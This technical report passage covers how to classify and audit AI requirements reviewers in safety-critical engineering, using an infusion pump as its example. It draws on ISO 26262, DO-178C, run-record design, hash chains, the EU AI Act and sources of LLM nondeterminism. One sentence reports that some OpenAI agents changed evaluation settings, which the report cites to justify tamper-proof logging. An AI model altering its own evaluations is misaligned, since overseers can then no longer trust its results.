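The guidance was still a draft when Drapeau compared it with Annex 22 in August 2026. In July, Bilodeau reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026) that turnover among senior staff had made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain. The FDA's device centre is considering a similar approach for medical devices that contain generative AI. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) describes an August discussion paper that grades these devices by how independently they act and by what happens if someone relies on a wrong output. The centre doubts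 that exhaustive testing is practical for them and is considering an evaluation modelled on how clinicians earn their credentials. These proposals would apply to an AI inside the pump but not to one that reviewed the pump's requirements.

### How ISO 26262 classifies a software tool

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, includes a procedure for deciding how much confidence carmakers need in the software tools they use in development. The rating applies to a particular use of the tool, so the same program can receive different ratings in two projects.

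The procedure starts with a rating of the tool's impact. The rating is TI1 if the user can argue that a malfunction of the tool could neither introduce an error into a safety-related part of the vehicle nor fail to detect one. Otherwise it is TI2. A program that makes slides for staff meetings would get TI1. A program that checks requirements gets TI2 even if it can't change them, because it can miss an error.

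The next factor is tool error detection, the confidence that a tool's error will be prevented or caught. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 means medium confidence, and TD3 covers all other cases, including errors that people would find only by luck. The protection may come from checks inside the tool, a second tool or later steps in the project. For example, a code generator can get TD1 if engineers fully verify its code afterwards.

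The two ratings together give the tool confidence level, or TCL:

| | TD1 (high confidence) | TD2 (medium) | TD3 (all other cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 (cannot introduce or miss an error) | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 (can introduce or miss an error) | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

Despite the name, a higher tool confidence level (TCL) means that the tool needs more evidence to support its use. At TCL1 the user does not have to qualify the tool. At TCL2 and TCL3 the user must do so by some combination of four methods: pointing to successful past use, evaluating how the supplier developed the tool, validating it by tests, or choosing a tool developed under a safety standard. For TCL3 tools in the most safety-critical projects, the standard favours the last two. Developers did not build general-purpose language models under a safety standard, so of those two methods only validation is available,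 and it requires measuring how often the model is wrong.

Neither rating depends on whether the tool gives the same output twice. A TD1 rating exempts users from all the qualification work, so they have an incentive to claim it. When the right rating is in doubt, the standard calls for the more cautious one.

### NVIDIA's requirements reviewer

Di Miscio and Saracino (2026) of NVIDIA, in *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*, apply this method to a tool much like the pump manufacturer's AI reviewer. The tool uses language models to check the software requirements for DriveOS, NVIDIA's operating system for vehicles. It looks for requirements that are incorrect, incomplete, inconsistent or badly broken down into smaller ones, but cannot edit them. An engineer reads its verdicts and decides what to do.

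Di Miscio and Saracino divide the tool's work into eight phases. Five are deterministic, such as fetching the requirements and storing the results. Two are mixed, and in the other, language models analyse the text. For each phase they consider what could go wrong and whether the error could reach the output. Four risks remain. Ordinary software checks can deal with two of them, garbled input and garbled output, but the other two, false alarms and missed defects, come from the language models.

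Their classification has three parts:

- Tool impact is TI2, because the tool can mask an error in a safety-related requirement.
- Tool error detection is TD1. The reasons are safeguards in the tool's design, checks on its inputs and outputs, rules for how engineers use it, and later activities in the project.
- The expected result is TCL1, so the tool would need no qualification.

They qualify this result with the condition that the tool "must not be used as sole evidence" that the requirements are adequate. Its findings can serve as supporting evidence, and the safety argument should present the review as one that people did with the tool's help. This condition is close to the rule that no safety claim should rest solely on an AI output that nobody else can check or derive again.

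The tool's designers also prefer false alarms to missed defects, the opposite of Heelan's instruction to o3, because they think an unnecessary second look at a requirement takes little effort. To limit false alarms, they propose measures such as having several models vote, although a vote can discard a correct finding.

### Is TD1 justified for a missed defect?

For false alarms, TD1 is easy to defend because an engineer can read the requirement the tool flagged. But only an activity that would have found the defect without the tool will catch one the tool missed.

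Later tests may not catch the defect, because test engineers usually write tests from the requirements, and a faulty requirement produces a faulty test. For requirement 212, a tester would request a dose, request another as soon as the first ends, and record a pass when the pump delivers it. To catch the defect, somebody has to start from the hazard and try to make the pump deliver too much, regardless of what the requirements allow. Di Miscio and Saracino expect a missed defect to be found late in development, causing rework and possibly affecting safety. Under ISO 26262, late detection counts only if it happens before the product can hurt anyone.

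The other protection is human review, but relying on it is in tension with NVIDIA's reason for using the tool. Di Miscio and Saracino argue that people cannot do the work alone, because thousands of documents and other work products form tens of millions of pairs (7,000 items form about 24 million), and comparing them would take tens of thousands of working days. But if people can't make those comparisons, they can't catch what the tool misses in them either. TD1 may be right for a single requirement that an engineer reads in full, but the tool may be the only check for conflicts between requirements in different documents.

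People may also review less carefully once a tool has found no problems. Di Miscio and Saracino list this complacency as a risk. In one case, staff at a drug manufacturer that received an FDA warning letter in April 2026 reportedly blamed an AI tool for not flagging a requirement they had missed (Mondaq, *FDA Moves On Two Fronts*, 2026).

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose engineers working alone miss 20% of defects, the AI reviewer misses 30%, and engineers confirm every real defect it reports. If they still read everything as carefully, and their misses are independent of the tool's, only 6% of defects get past both (0.3 × 0.2). If they skim the requirements the tool has passed and miss 60% of the defects there, 18% get through, which is hardly better than having no tool. If they read only what the tool flags, 30% get through, which is worse than having no tool.

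TD1 is therefore justified for missed defects only if the other checks are strong enough without the tool and the company keeps doing them at full strength. The condition about sole evidence follows from this. The tool is still useful because it finds defects earlier and adds a second look. If the company later cuts the human review because the tool works so well, the use would belong in TD2 or TD3, and the company would have to qualify the tool.

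A company could test its claim to TD1 by planting defects in a set of requirements, running the whole process and counting how many of the defects the tool missed were caught by later steps. NVIDIA's classification names the types of protection but gives no catch rates. ISO 26262 does not set a number for "high" confidence, so the company would have to choose one and defend it. If the tool missed thirty defects and later steps caught them all, those steps could still be letting through nearly 10% of such defects, because a process with that rate would produce the same result about one time in twenty (0.905^30 ≈ 0.05).

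### Aircraft tools and the draft ISO/IEC 22440

Aviation rules more directly address the use of a tool to justify cutting other checks. Under DO-178C, the standard for software on aircraft, a developer must qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. The companion document DO-330 (2011) sets out the work for five qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. A tool that writes part of the aircraft's software can insert an error, so for the most critical software it needs TQL-1. A tool that can only miss errors normally needs TQL-5, but if the developer uses its results to justify dropping another check, it needs TQL-4 for the two most critical classes of software.

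Under these rules, an AI reviewer would need qualification if it replaced a full human review, but not if it only added to one. To qualify the tool, its developer would have to state what it is supposed to find and show that it finds it.

Aviation regulators have also had to define "deterministic". DO-178B, the 1992 predecessor of DO-178C, allowed developers to qualify only deterministic tools, meaning tools that give the same output for the same input in the same environment. In Order 8110.49 (2003), the US Federal Aviation Administration considered that definition too strict for most tools. It accepted variation if the developer could show that every possible output for a given input was correct, but kept the strict definition for tools that affect the final program on the aircraft.

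This is a better test than the one in the draft Annex 22 because it allows outputs to differ only in harmless ways. An AI reviewer could describe the defect in requirement 212 in ten different ways and pass. A reviewer that objects to the requirement in one run and approves it in the next would fail, because the two outputs can't both be right. Showing that every possible output is correct is hard, and no one can do it for a language model by sampling its answers.

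The general standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, similarly separates development tools that can introduce an error into the software from tools that can only fail to reveal one. ISO and IEC are preparing ISO/IEC 22440 for AI in such systems. The draft follows a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which grades AI by its use, with separate levels for AI that runs inside a safety system and AI that only helps engineers develop one, such as a requirements reviewer. The report also sorts the technology itself by whether engineers can show that it is safe using existing standards, can do so only with additional methods, or have no known method for doing so. The last class amounts to a form of exclusion.

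## What to record so that a conclusion can be reconstructed

The FDA's seven steps and the tool-qualification standards both rely on an assessor being able to look back at what an AI tool did. For the pump review, this means keeping a full run record. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, says the purpose of such a record is to establish what the agent did and whether the record can be trusted. The manufacturer has to plan for both before the run starts because, as *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out, an investigator cannot later add a field that the system never captured.

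### Source documents and their hashes

An inspector first needs to know what material the conclusion covers. "The 400 requirements" is too vague, because engineers keep revising requirements. If someone rewords requirement 212 a week after the review, the all-clear applies only to the old wording. The manufacturer should keep an exact copy of the file it gave the reviewer, along with the file's hash.

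A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed calculation produces from a file. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. No publicly known method can make a second file with the same hash or recover a file from its hash. If an inspector hashes the archived requirements and gets the recorded value, the file has not changed since that value was computed.

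A matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since it was hashed. It doesn't show that the requirements are correct, that the model read them, or when someone computed the hash. If the review program hashes the text when sending it to the model, the hash links that text to that run. If an engineer hashes the file at the end of the project, the hash can't reveal earlier changes. Saving a spreadsheet in a new format also changes its hash, even if every requirement reads the same, so the manufacturer has to keep the original file.

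### Prompts, model, settings and software

The full prompt shows what the model had to do. It includes the standing instructions, the question, the source text and the descriptions of any tools. Without it, nobody can check how the instructions defined an overdose.

A saved prompt template is not enough to reconstruct a conclusion, because the program that fills it in sometimes shortens long documents to fit the model's input limit. If the program cut off a list of requirements after requirement 200, the template would not show it. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes an auditing tool that avoids this problem by logging both the full text assembled before each model call and the request actually sent to the provider.

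The model field determines which track record applies. A miss rate measured on one snapshot is little use if a different snapshot did the review. The auditing tool in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* logs two names for each run, the one the user requested and the one the provider reported, since the two can differ. (An exact name doesn't keep the model available, of course.)

The temperature, seed and output length limit show how the program chose tokens and whether it might have cut the answer short. Without a record of these settings, an inspector who repeats the review and gets a different answer can't rule out having used different ones.

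Software versions cover the code around the model, which assembles prompts, runs searches and interprets answers. Hydari and Iqbal list parsing rules, retries, fallbacks and timeouts among the things that can change the steps an agent takes. If one version of the review program treats an empty answer as "no problem found", a failed model call will be counted as an all-clear. An investigator can discover this only by finding out which version ran.

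### Raw output, human edits and discarded runs

The raw output is the text the model returned, before a program extracted a verdict from it. It shows what the model concluded and with what reservations. For example, the model might have written that no requirement permits an overdose, but only if requirement 88, which caps the total dose, also applies to doses the patient requests. A results table would reduce this to "no findings". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes an arrangement for agents' memory that would also work here, in which one program only adds to the original record and another builds summaries from it. If a summary leaves something out, someone can go back to the original.

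To show whose conclusion the safety case contains, the record of human edits needs the text before and after each change, the name of the person who made it, and the reason. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls miss many serious failures because these come from confusion about who was responsible or from oversight that nobody exercised. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose logging approvals and waivers as events, with their reasons. In one of their scenarios, a health system investigates delayed follow-up care and needs to know how often clinicians accepted an AI's draft notes almost unchanged. The record should also include the time of each approval, because if an engineer approved 400 verdicts in four minutes, the safety case shouldn't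 describe that as a review.

The manufacturer should keep a record of every discarded run, including automatic retries, so that a reader can tell how many attempts the tool had at the answer in the file. Each record should include the output, the reason for discarding it, the name of the person who decided, and the number of the run that replaced it. Retries matter because they can hide an objection. For example, the reviewer might object to requirement 212 but put the objection in the wrong format, so the program rejects the answer and asks again, and the second answer might raise no objection. The engineer would never see the first answer and would have selected a run without knowing it. Nian and colleagues report that existing logging tools often leave out retries, fallbacks and approvals.

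A plan written beforehand lets readers see when runs are missing. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (Rahman, 2026) reports 720 planned model calls and 713 retained rows of results. Readers can tell that seven are missing only because the paper gives the planned number.

### Why an agent needs a longer record

When an engineer asks a model one question, the prompt contains everything the model will see. An agent's later prompts don't exist yet when the run starts. Hydari and Iqbal describe the process in rounds. In round *r* the agent has a state S_r, which includes its goal, the conversation so far, any retrieved material, the available tools and the condition of the outside world, E_r. The model produces an output Y_r, and the program turns it into an action A_r, such as a search. The action brings back an observation O_r, and the agent updates its state:

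O_r = Env(A_r, E_r)

S_(r+1) = Update(S_r, Y_r, A_r, O_r)

Env stands for whatever carries out the action, such as a database. The next state depends on the model's output and on the outside world at that moment, and the first prompt determines neither. Suppose the pump reviewer looks up a drug's maximum dose in a hospital database on Monday, and the hospital corrects the figure on Wednesday. An investigator who repeats the same lookup on Friday gets a different number.

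The record needs every tool call with its exact arguments and full result. Nian and colleagues distinguish actions that a log covers from actions that someone can recover from it. If a log notes a database call but omits the query and the returned data, it covers the call, but nobody can find out what the agent learned. *ContextNest* (2026) describes a system that supplies documents to agents and logs each document's address, version, author, last edit and time of access. For live sources, the system also logs the server and a hash of the returned content.

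*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes three ways to revisit a stored run: reading the record, rerunning a model on the recorded tool results, and rerunning everything against live systems. Only reading the record is reconstruction. Rerunning on the recorded tool results is a good way to test whether a new model would reach the same verdict from the same material, and *NovaFabric* is right to call a fresh run a new experiment.

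*The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that stores each model response under a hash of the entire request. During a replay, the system looks up the stored response instead of calling the model. A successful strict replay therefore shows that the surrounding program behaves the same way when given the same responses. It doesn't show whether the model would produce those responses again, so the paper's description of it as "a proof that the run is reproducible" is true only in a narrow sense.

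The inputs to each step matter because a well-formatted final output can hide poor evidence. Rahman gave a model 60 consumer-complaint cases with the evidence either intact, compressed, partly missing or contradictory, and passed each through three stages: a decision, an audit of it and an escalation. In all nine comparisons, the stages succeeded less often with degraded evidence than with intact evidence, yet more of their outputs were in the correct format, though three of those increases could be chance. The study used one model and measured success partly by that model's own judgements. Still, an inspector who sees only a well-formatted verdict shouldn't assume that the last stage received the full requirements.

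### The Constitutional Meta-STPA tool

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a hazard-analysis tool that keeps much of this record automatically and was tested on several systems, including an infusion pump. The tool, Constitutional Meta-STPA, follows Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an established method for identifying accidents that arise when working parts interact unsafely. The analyst lists the losses to prevent, the hazards that could cause them and the commands each controller can give. For every command, the analyst asks what would happen if the controller failed to give it, gave it when it was unsafe, gave it at the wrong time, or stopped it too soon or continued it too long. Any of these that would be dangerous is an "unsafe control action", and the analyst writes a safety constraint to prevent it.

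In the tool, a language model proposes the losses, hazards and commands. An ordinary program then creates four slots for every command, and the model must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies. This prevents the model from skipping a slot, but it can still fail to propose a command.

The "constitution" is a list of instructions that the tool adds to the prompt. Twenty-one of them concern the analysis, and eight concern matters such as logging and security. The team derived those eight by applying STPA to the tool itself, which revealed hazards such as a model call that nobody logs and instructions that change between runs. The tool addresses these hazards with two files:

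- The manifest describes the whole run. It holds the versions of the tool, its code and the Python language, the name and hash of the system description, the model, temperature and seed, the hash of the constitution, and the full command that started the run.
- The call log gains a line for every model call, with the time, the step, the model and settings, hashes and lengths of the prompt and response, token counts, the delay and any error.

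The constitution is worth recording because instructions can change the output a great deal. On 20 requests designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, adding the 21 analysis instructions raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2.

The error field matters too. In the tests, the program could not read eight of one model's answers, and the tool marked those slots "not applicable". Someone who saw only the finished analysis could mistake that for a judgement that no hazard exists.

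Tetteh and colleagues do not promise identical output. The tool sends its requests through OpenRouter, which forwards them to various providers and may change the route, so fixing the seed and temperature does not guarantee the same result. Tetteh and colleagues rely instead on the audit trail, which records what the tool sent and received, and argue that it makes silent changes detectable. This holds for the system description and the constitution, which the user has on file. It is less convincing for the model, because a different response hash could come from a changed model or from ordinary variation between runs. The manifest would be stronger if it also recorded the model name that the provider reported, as the auditing tool in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* does.

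The tool can also compare models. Five models, all now old, analysed the pump and two other systems. GPT-4o averaged 45 entries for unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 183. On the pump, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 120 entries with each of three seeds, but the matching counts don't show that its analysis is repeatable. The tool creates four slots per command, so a model that proposes 30 commands always produces 120 entries, whatever it writes in them. A keyword scan gave slightly different results for the three analyses, so their text can't have been identical.

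The measured agreement between models also depends on how the tool compares their outputs. An early version matched items by their identifiers and reported total disagreement when two models gave the same controller different names. Matching by shared words paired up 22% of the unsafe control actions, and matching by meaning paired up 75%. A record of agreement between models should therefore include the comparison method.

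A controlled rerun did not reproduce one early result. The team had the tool analyse itself under five versions of the constitution, from an empty one to the full set, and used a keyword scan to count how many of the eight logging and security principles appeared in the analysis. In an exploratory run, the count rose as the constitution grew, reaching all eight only with the full set. The team then repeated the comparison with the same system description and two models, a fixed seed and a temperature of zero, so that only the constitution changed. The scan found six principles with the empty constitution and three with the full one. Over three seeds, the averages were 4.7 and 3.0 respectively, and the team attributed most of the variation between versions to noise. They dropped the claim and reported the failure.

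A perfect run record would not have prevented this mistake. It would have let anyone trace the eight principles in the exploratory run back to the text, but the conclusion about the constitution would still have been wrong. Safety engineers did not independently score the study's analyses, so the study is better evidence for how to design a record than for the quality of the hazard lists.

### Full text or hashes only

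By default, the Meta-STPA call log stores only hashes of prompts and responses, unless the engineer switches on full text. This protects confidential material, such as trade secrets in requirements or patients' details in a review of incident reports.

A hash can verify a text only if somebody still has the text. The tool saves the finished analysis in full, so a hash-only log is enough for many purposes. But the log keeps only a hash of any raw response that the program rejected or reformatted, and that response may contain the objection to requirement 212.

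Keeping everything creates a legal problem when the text includes personal data. *Reproducing an AI Decision Eighteen Months Later*, a software engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, notes that EU privacy law gives people a right to have their data deleted, while other rules require companies to keep logs. The post recommends keeping only hashes and references in the permanent record and putting personal data in a separate store that allows deletion. After a deletion, an inspector can see that a text existed but can't read it.

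A hash may also reveal the original text if there are few possibilities for what that text could be. A century contains only about 36,500 dates, so anyone who has the hash of a date of birth can hash every one of those dates and find the match. Adding a long secret random value to the text before hashing prevents this.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) offers a compromise in which the recorder encrypts the full text and the owner can disclose single entries to an inspector. The owner must keep the keys for as long as the record. This is probably the best choice for the pump review, since the requirements contain no patient data and the main concern is keeping the design secret. If the source documents contain patients' details that the review doesn't need, the manufacturer should remove them before the run.

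### Who may write to the record

The program that runs the reviewer should write the record automatically, and neither the model nor the engineer who wants a favorable result should be able to alter it. OpenAI reported that some of its agents changed evaluation settings in July 2026, so this precaution has to cover the model as well as people. The auditing tool in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* does not expose its logger to the agent under test. Denying the agent write access to the log's storage location is safer still.

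Many systems protect a log with a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

h_i = H(e_i, h_(i−1))

Here e_i is entry number *i* and H is the hash calculation. If someone changes entry 5, its hash changes, and so do all the hashes after it. Nian and colleagues rank a hash chain above a log that only forbids deletion and below one with digital signatures, which outsiders can check without relying on the original system. The added delay is small. In one system they describe, checking an agent's action and writing a signed, chained entry took about 8 milliseconds, while a typical model call takes at least a second.

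A hash chain does not stop someone who controls the whole log from altering it. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening AI-designed genomes, explains that this person can rewrite the log from any point and recompute the hashes, or cut off the end, because a shortened chain is still valid. The remedy is to give the latest hash and the number of entries to an outside party. The pump manufacturer could send them to its independent assessor at the end of each day.

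A hash chain protects only the entries that someone put in, so even an unaltered chain can be incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a test with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the agent software's own log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The manufacturer could get similar protection by sending every model request through a gateway that engineers can't bypass. An assessor could also compare the number of recorded runs with the provider's usage statement, which would reveal an unrecorded run.

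Entries can also disappear by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) measured a system that silently lost about 10% of the records when two processes wrote to the log at the same time, and 31% when eight did. A manufacturer that splits 400 requirements among eight parallel reviewers should number the entries in advance and check for gaps.

### What Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires

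Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logging for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor both the system after it goes on sale and its operation. The level of traceability must suit the system's purpose.

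Among high-risk systems, Article 12 gives a minimum list of fields to log only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system checked, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. The article doesn't mention prompts, seeds or model snapshots, and it doesn't require that runs be repeatable.

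It also does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), an amendment adopted in July 2026, applies the article from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, which include the law on medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

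The pump's AI reviewer would probably fall outside Article 12 even then. Under the amendment, an AI system counts as a safety component if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. An AI inside the pump that limits the dose could meet that test, but the reviewer is a design tool and not part of the pump. The manufacturer therefore can't take its list of fields from the Act. The retention period may also be too short. tianpan.co gives a minimum of six months for the automatic logs of high-risk systems, and logs kept only that long would be gone by the time someone investigated an accident two years after the review.

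### A run record for the pump review

A short record for one run of the pump review might look like this. All the entries are invented, and the hashes are abbreviated.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | Run 3, 14 October 2026, 09:12 to 09:31 UTC |
| Source document | Pump requirements, revision F, 400 items; file archived; SHA-256 9c41…e07b |
| Instructions | Review prompt, version 6; full text archived; SHA-256 51d0…a3f2 |
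| Model | Requested "reviewer-large"; provider reported "reviewer-large-2026-08-20" |
| Settings | Temperature 0; seed 42; output limit 8,000 tokens |
| Software | Review program 2.3.1; search service run by an outside vendor, version 5.4 |
| Step 1, tool call | Search for "maximum dose" |
| Step 1, result | 38 requirements; numbers and full text archived; 212 not among them |
| Step 2, model call | Instructions plus the result of step 1; SHA-256 of the request d36b…90c8 |
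| Raw output | "None of the requirements reviewed permits an overdose." |
| Human edits | L. Moreau changed "requirements reviewed" to "400 requirements"; reason given: clarity |
| Other runs | Run 1: all-clear. Run 2: stopped by a network failure, excluded by L. Moreau, replaced by run 3 |

An inspector can reject this all-clear in a few minutes. The model received 38 requirements, and an engineer edited its statement into a claim about 400. Requirement 212, which describes the extra dose as a "bolus", was not among the 38. The manufacturer now knows it has to fix the search and recheck every product it reviewed the same way.

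Now suppose that the record has the requirements, the instructions, the model, the settings and the search term, and lacks only the result of step 1. After an overdose, an investigator wants to know why the review missed requirement 212. The search may not have returned it, or the model may have seen it and judged it harmless. Repeating the search doesn't show which happened, because the vendor has since changed how the service ranks results. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that a question is undecidable if every relevant entry lacks a field that the question depends on, however many events the log contains.

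The hash of the step 2 request covers the missing text, but the investigator could use it only to test guesses. There are more than 10^50 ways to choose 38 requirements from 400. The manufacturer would have to treat both the search and the model's judgement as suspect, and recheck every product that relied on either.

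## Why the same input gives different outputs, and how to make a rerun match

An investigator with a complete run record can still rerun a review and get different text. The four main causes are random sampling, rounding that depends on the order of additions, the number of other requests the server is handling, and differences in hardware or software. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can control all four. Someone who uses a hosted model can control at most the sampling, and some providers no longer offer settings for that.

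### Random sampling

At any temperature above zero, the decoding program draws each token at random, so two runs will usually differ unless they use the same seed. On a busy server, even the same seed may not be enough. The server works on many requests at once, and if it assigns random numbers by a request's place in the group, a request gets different numbers whenever another one finishes and the places shift. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by tying the random numbers to the request. SGLang, a free program for running open-weight models, can do the same by calculating the random numbers from a seed that comes with each request, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*.

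At temperature zero there is no draw, and many engineers expect identical output. They often don't get it, because of the way computers add.

### Rounding and the order of additions

Computers keep only a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, 1230 + 4 is 1234, which it rounds to 1230, and adding the other 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1238, which it rounds to 1240. So

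(1230 + 4) + 4 = 1230, but 1230 + (4 + 4) = 1240

Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a program that adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The true sum is zero, but the program gets 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

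Language models usually run at low numerical precision. BF16, a common format, stores each number in 16 bits and keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, so 1.00012 becomes 1. The 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven.

Most models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do thousands of additions at once. The operations that produce a model's output add in a fixed order as long as the GPU receives the same work, so if the same input gives different outputs, something must be changing that work. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. It argues that the popular explanation for varying outputs, that the order of additions depends on which part of the GPU finishes first, is mostly wrong.

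### Server load and machine differences

A server processes requests together in batches to save time, and the batch can change from one run to the next. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a GPU with two processing units that must add four numbers, a, b, c and d, for each request. With one request, the fastest method is to split the numbers between the units, which gives (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, both units have enough work without splitting, so each unit handles whole requests and adds the numbers in order, as ((a + b) + c) + d. The same request can therefore get a slightly different sum depending on how many others are in its batch.

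A calculation has batch invariance if its result for one request doesn't depend on the other requests processed with it. Standard serving software lacks this property, and Thinking Machines Lab considers changing server load the main reason that hosted models vary at temperature zero. The pump's manufacturer can't see the load, so the variation looks random, although the server would repeat its answers if exactly the same requests arrived together again.

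Other shortcuts have a similar effect. A server may process a long prompt in pieces, or reuse stored results for an opening passage it has already read, such as the reviewer's standing instructions. Some mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks, also limit how many tokens each sub-network can take. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) points out that other customers' tokens can then affect which sub-networks handle a request.

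The order of additions also changes with the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the software version. These don't vary from minute to minute as the load does, but an investigator two years later may not have the original equipment.

### From a rounding error to a different answer

A tiny change in a token's score usually does nothing, because the leading token is far ahead. It matters when two tokens are nearly tied. If only two tokens are possible and the first has probability p, a small change Δ in the gap between their scores changes p by about

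p(1 − p)Δ

At p = 0.5 that is 0.25Δ, but at p = 0.99 it is only about 0.01Δ.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) gave four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters the same ten exam questions 50 times per set-up, with other questions in the same batch. Token probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The shifts were about the same size for all four models, on three types of NVIDIA GPU and one Huawei processor.

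*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a near-tie that flipped. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so it wrote "know". In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the model wrote "have", and every later token depended on that change. In the pump review, a near-tie might decide whether the model looks for a cap on the total dose or moves to the next requirement.

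To measure how often answers diverge, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Later near-ties must have split the 992 further. The first split was harmless because both birthplaces are correct, but the experiment didn't measure how often a split changes a conclusion.

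### How much results vary

Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. Two of the models reason at length before answering. Each model ran in 12 set-ups, one for each combination of GPU type (two types), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32).

Accuracy varied most for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. With BF16, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 set-ups was about 9 percentage points. The length of its answers had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. The competition has only 30 problems, so each one moves the score by 3.3 points. On MATH500, a larger set, the same model's accuracy varied by only about 1 point, although its text diverged on more than 90% of the problems.

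Most differences in wording evidently did not change the score. But an average can stay the same while individual answers flip in both directions, and the result that matters for the pump is the verdict on requirement 212.

The team's remedy is more precision. With FP32, the model's accuracy on AIME no longer varied, and its text diverged on only 2.2% of the MATH500 problems. FP32 roughly doubles the memory and time a model needs, so the team also built a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. LayerCast used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. Extra precision makes flips rarer but can't rule them out, because the order of additions still changes.

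At a temperature of 0.7, the models' average scores on MATH500 still varied by 0.3 to 0.6 points between set-ups with BF16, although some of that may be ordinary sampling variation. Yuan and colleagues recommend using FP32 when relying on a single temperature-zero run, and otherwise doing several sampled runs and reporting the average with error bars.

Fu and colleagues suggest judging how fragile an output is from the token probabilities in a single run, which takes less computation. A text is more likely to diverge if it is long or has many near-ties between tokens. They haven't yet tested how well this method predicts changes in the text. For the pump review, it would be worth storing the probabilities of the top two tokens at each step, if the serving program provides them.

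Fu and colleagues found that probabilities varied more with larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found that they varied less. This may be because Fu's team used one GPU and batches of 2 to 16, while Yuan's team used several GPUs and batches of 8 to 32. Whatever the reason, choosing a supposedly stable batch size is not a reliable way to make a rerun match.

### How batch-invariant kernels work

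A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU. Batch-invariant kernels add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. According to Thinking Machines Lab, only three operations in a typical model need new kernels, because only these add up long lists of numbers:

- Normalisation rescales a list of numbers by their typical size. In the batch-invariant version, one GPU core handles each list from start to finish, even if other cores are idle.
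- Matrix multiplication does most of the arithmetic. The new kernel divides up the work in one fixed way for every batch size, which makes it about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library.
- Attention combines information from earlier tokens. A standard kernel might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 when the GPU has spare cores, and into fewer pieces when it is busy. The new kernel fixes the size of the pieces instead of their number, so 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

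With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. Thinking Machines Lab measured the slowdown separately, with an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU. A thousand requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improved attention kernel reduced that to 42 seconds.

### Deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang

Thinking Machines Lab built its demonstration on vLLM, another free program for running open-weight models. Both vLLM and SGLang now have a deterministic mode that users can turn on with one setting. When SGLang introduced its mode in September 2025, LMSYS reported that it made runs take 34% longer on average with the two fastest attention kernels.

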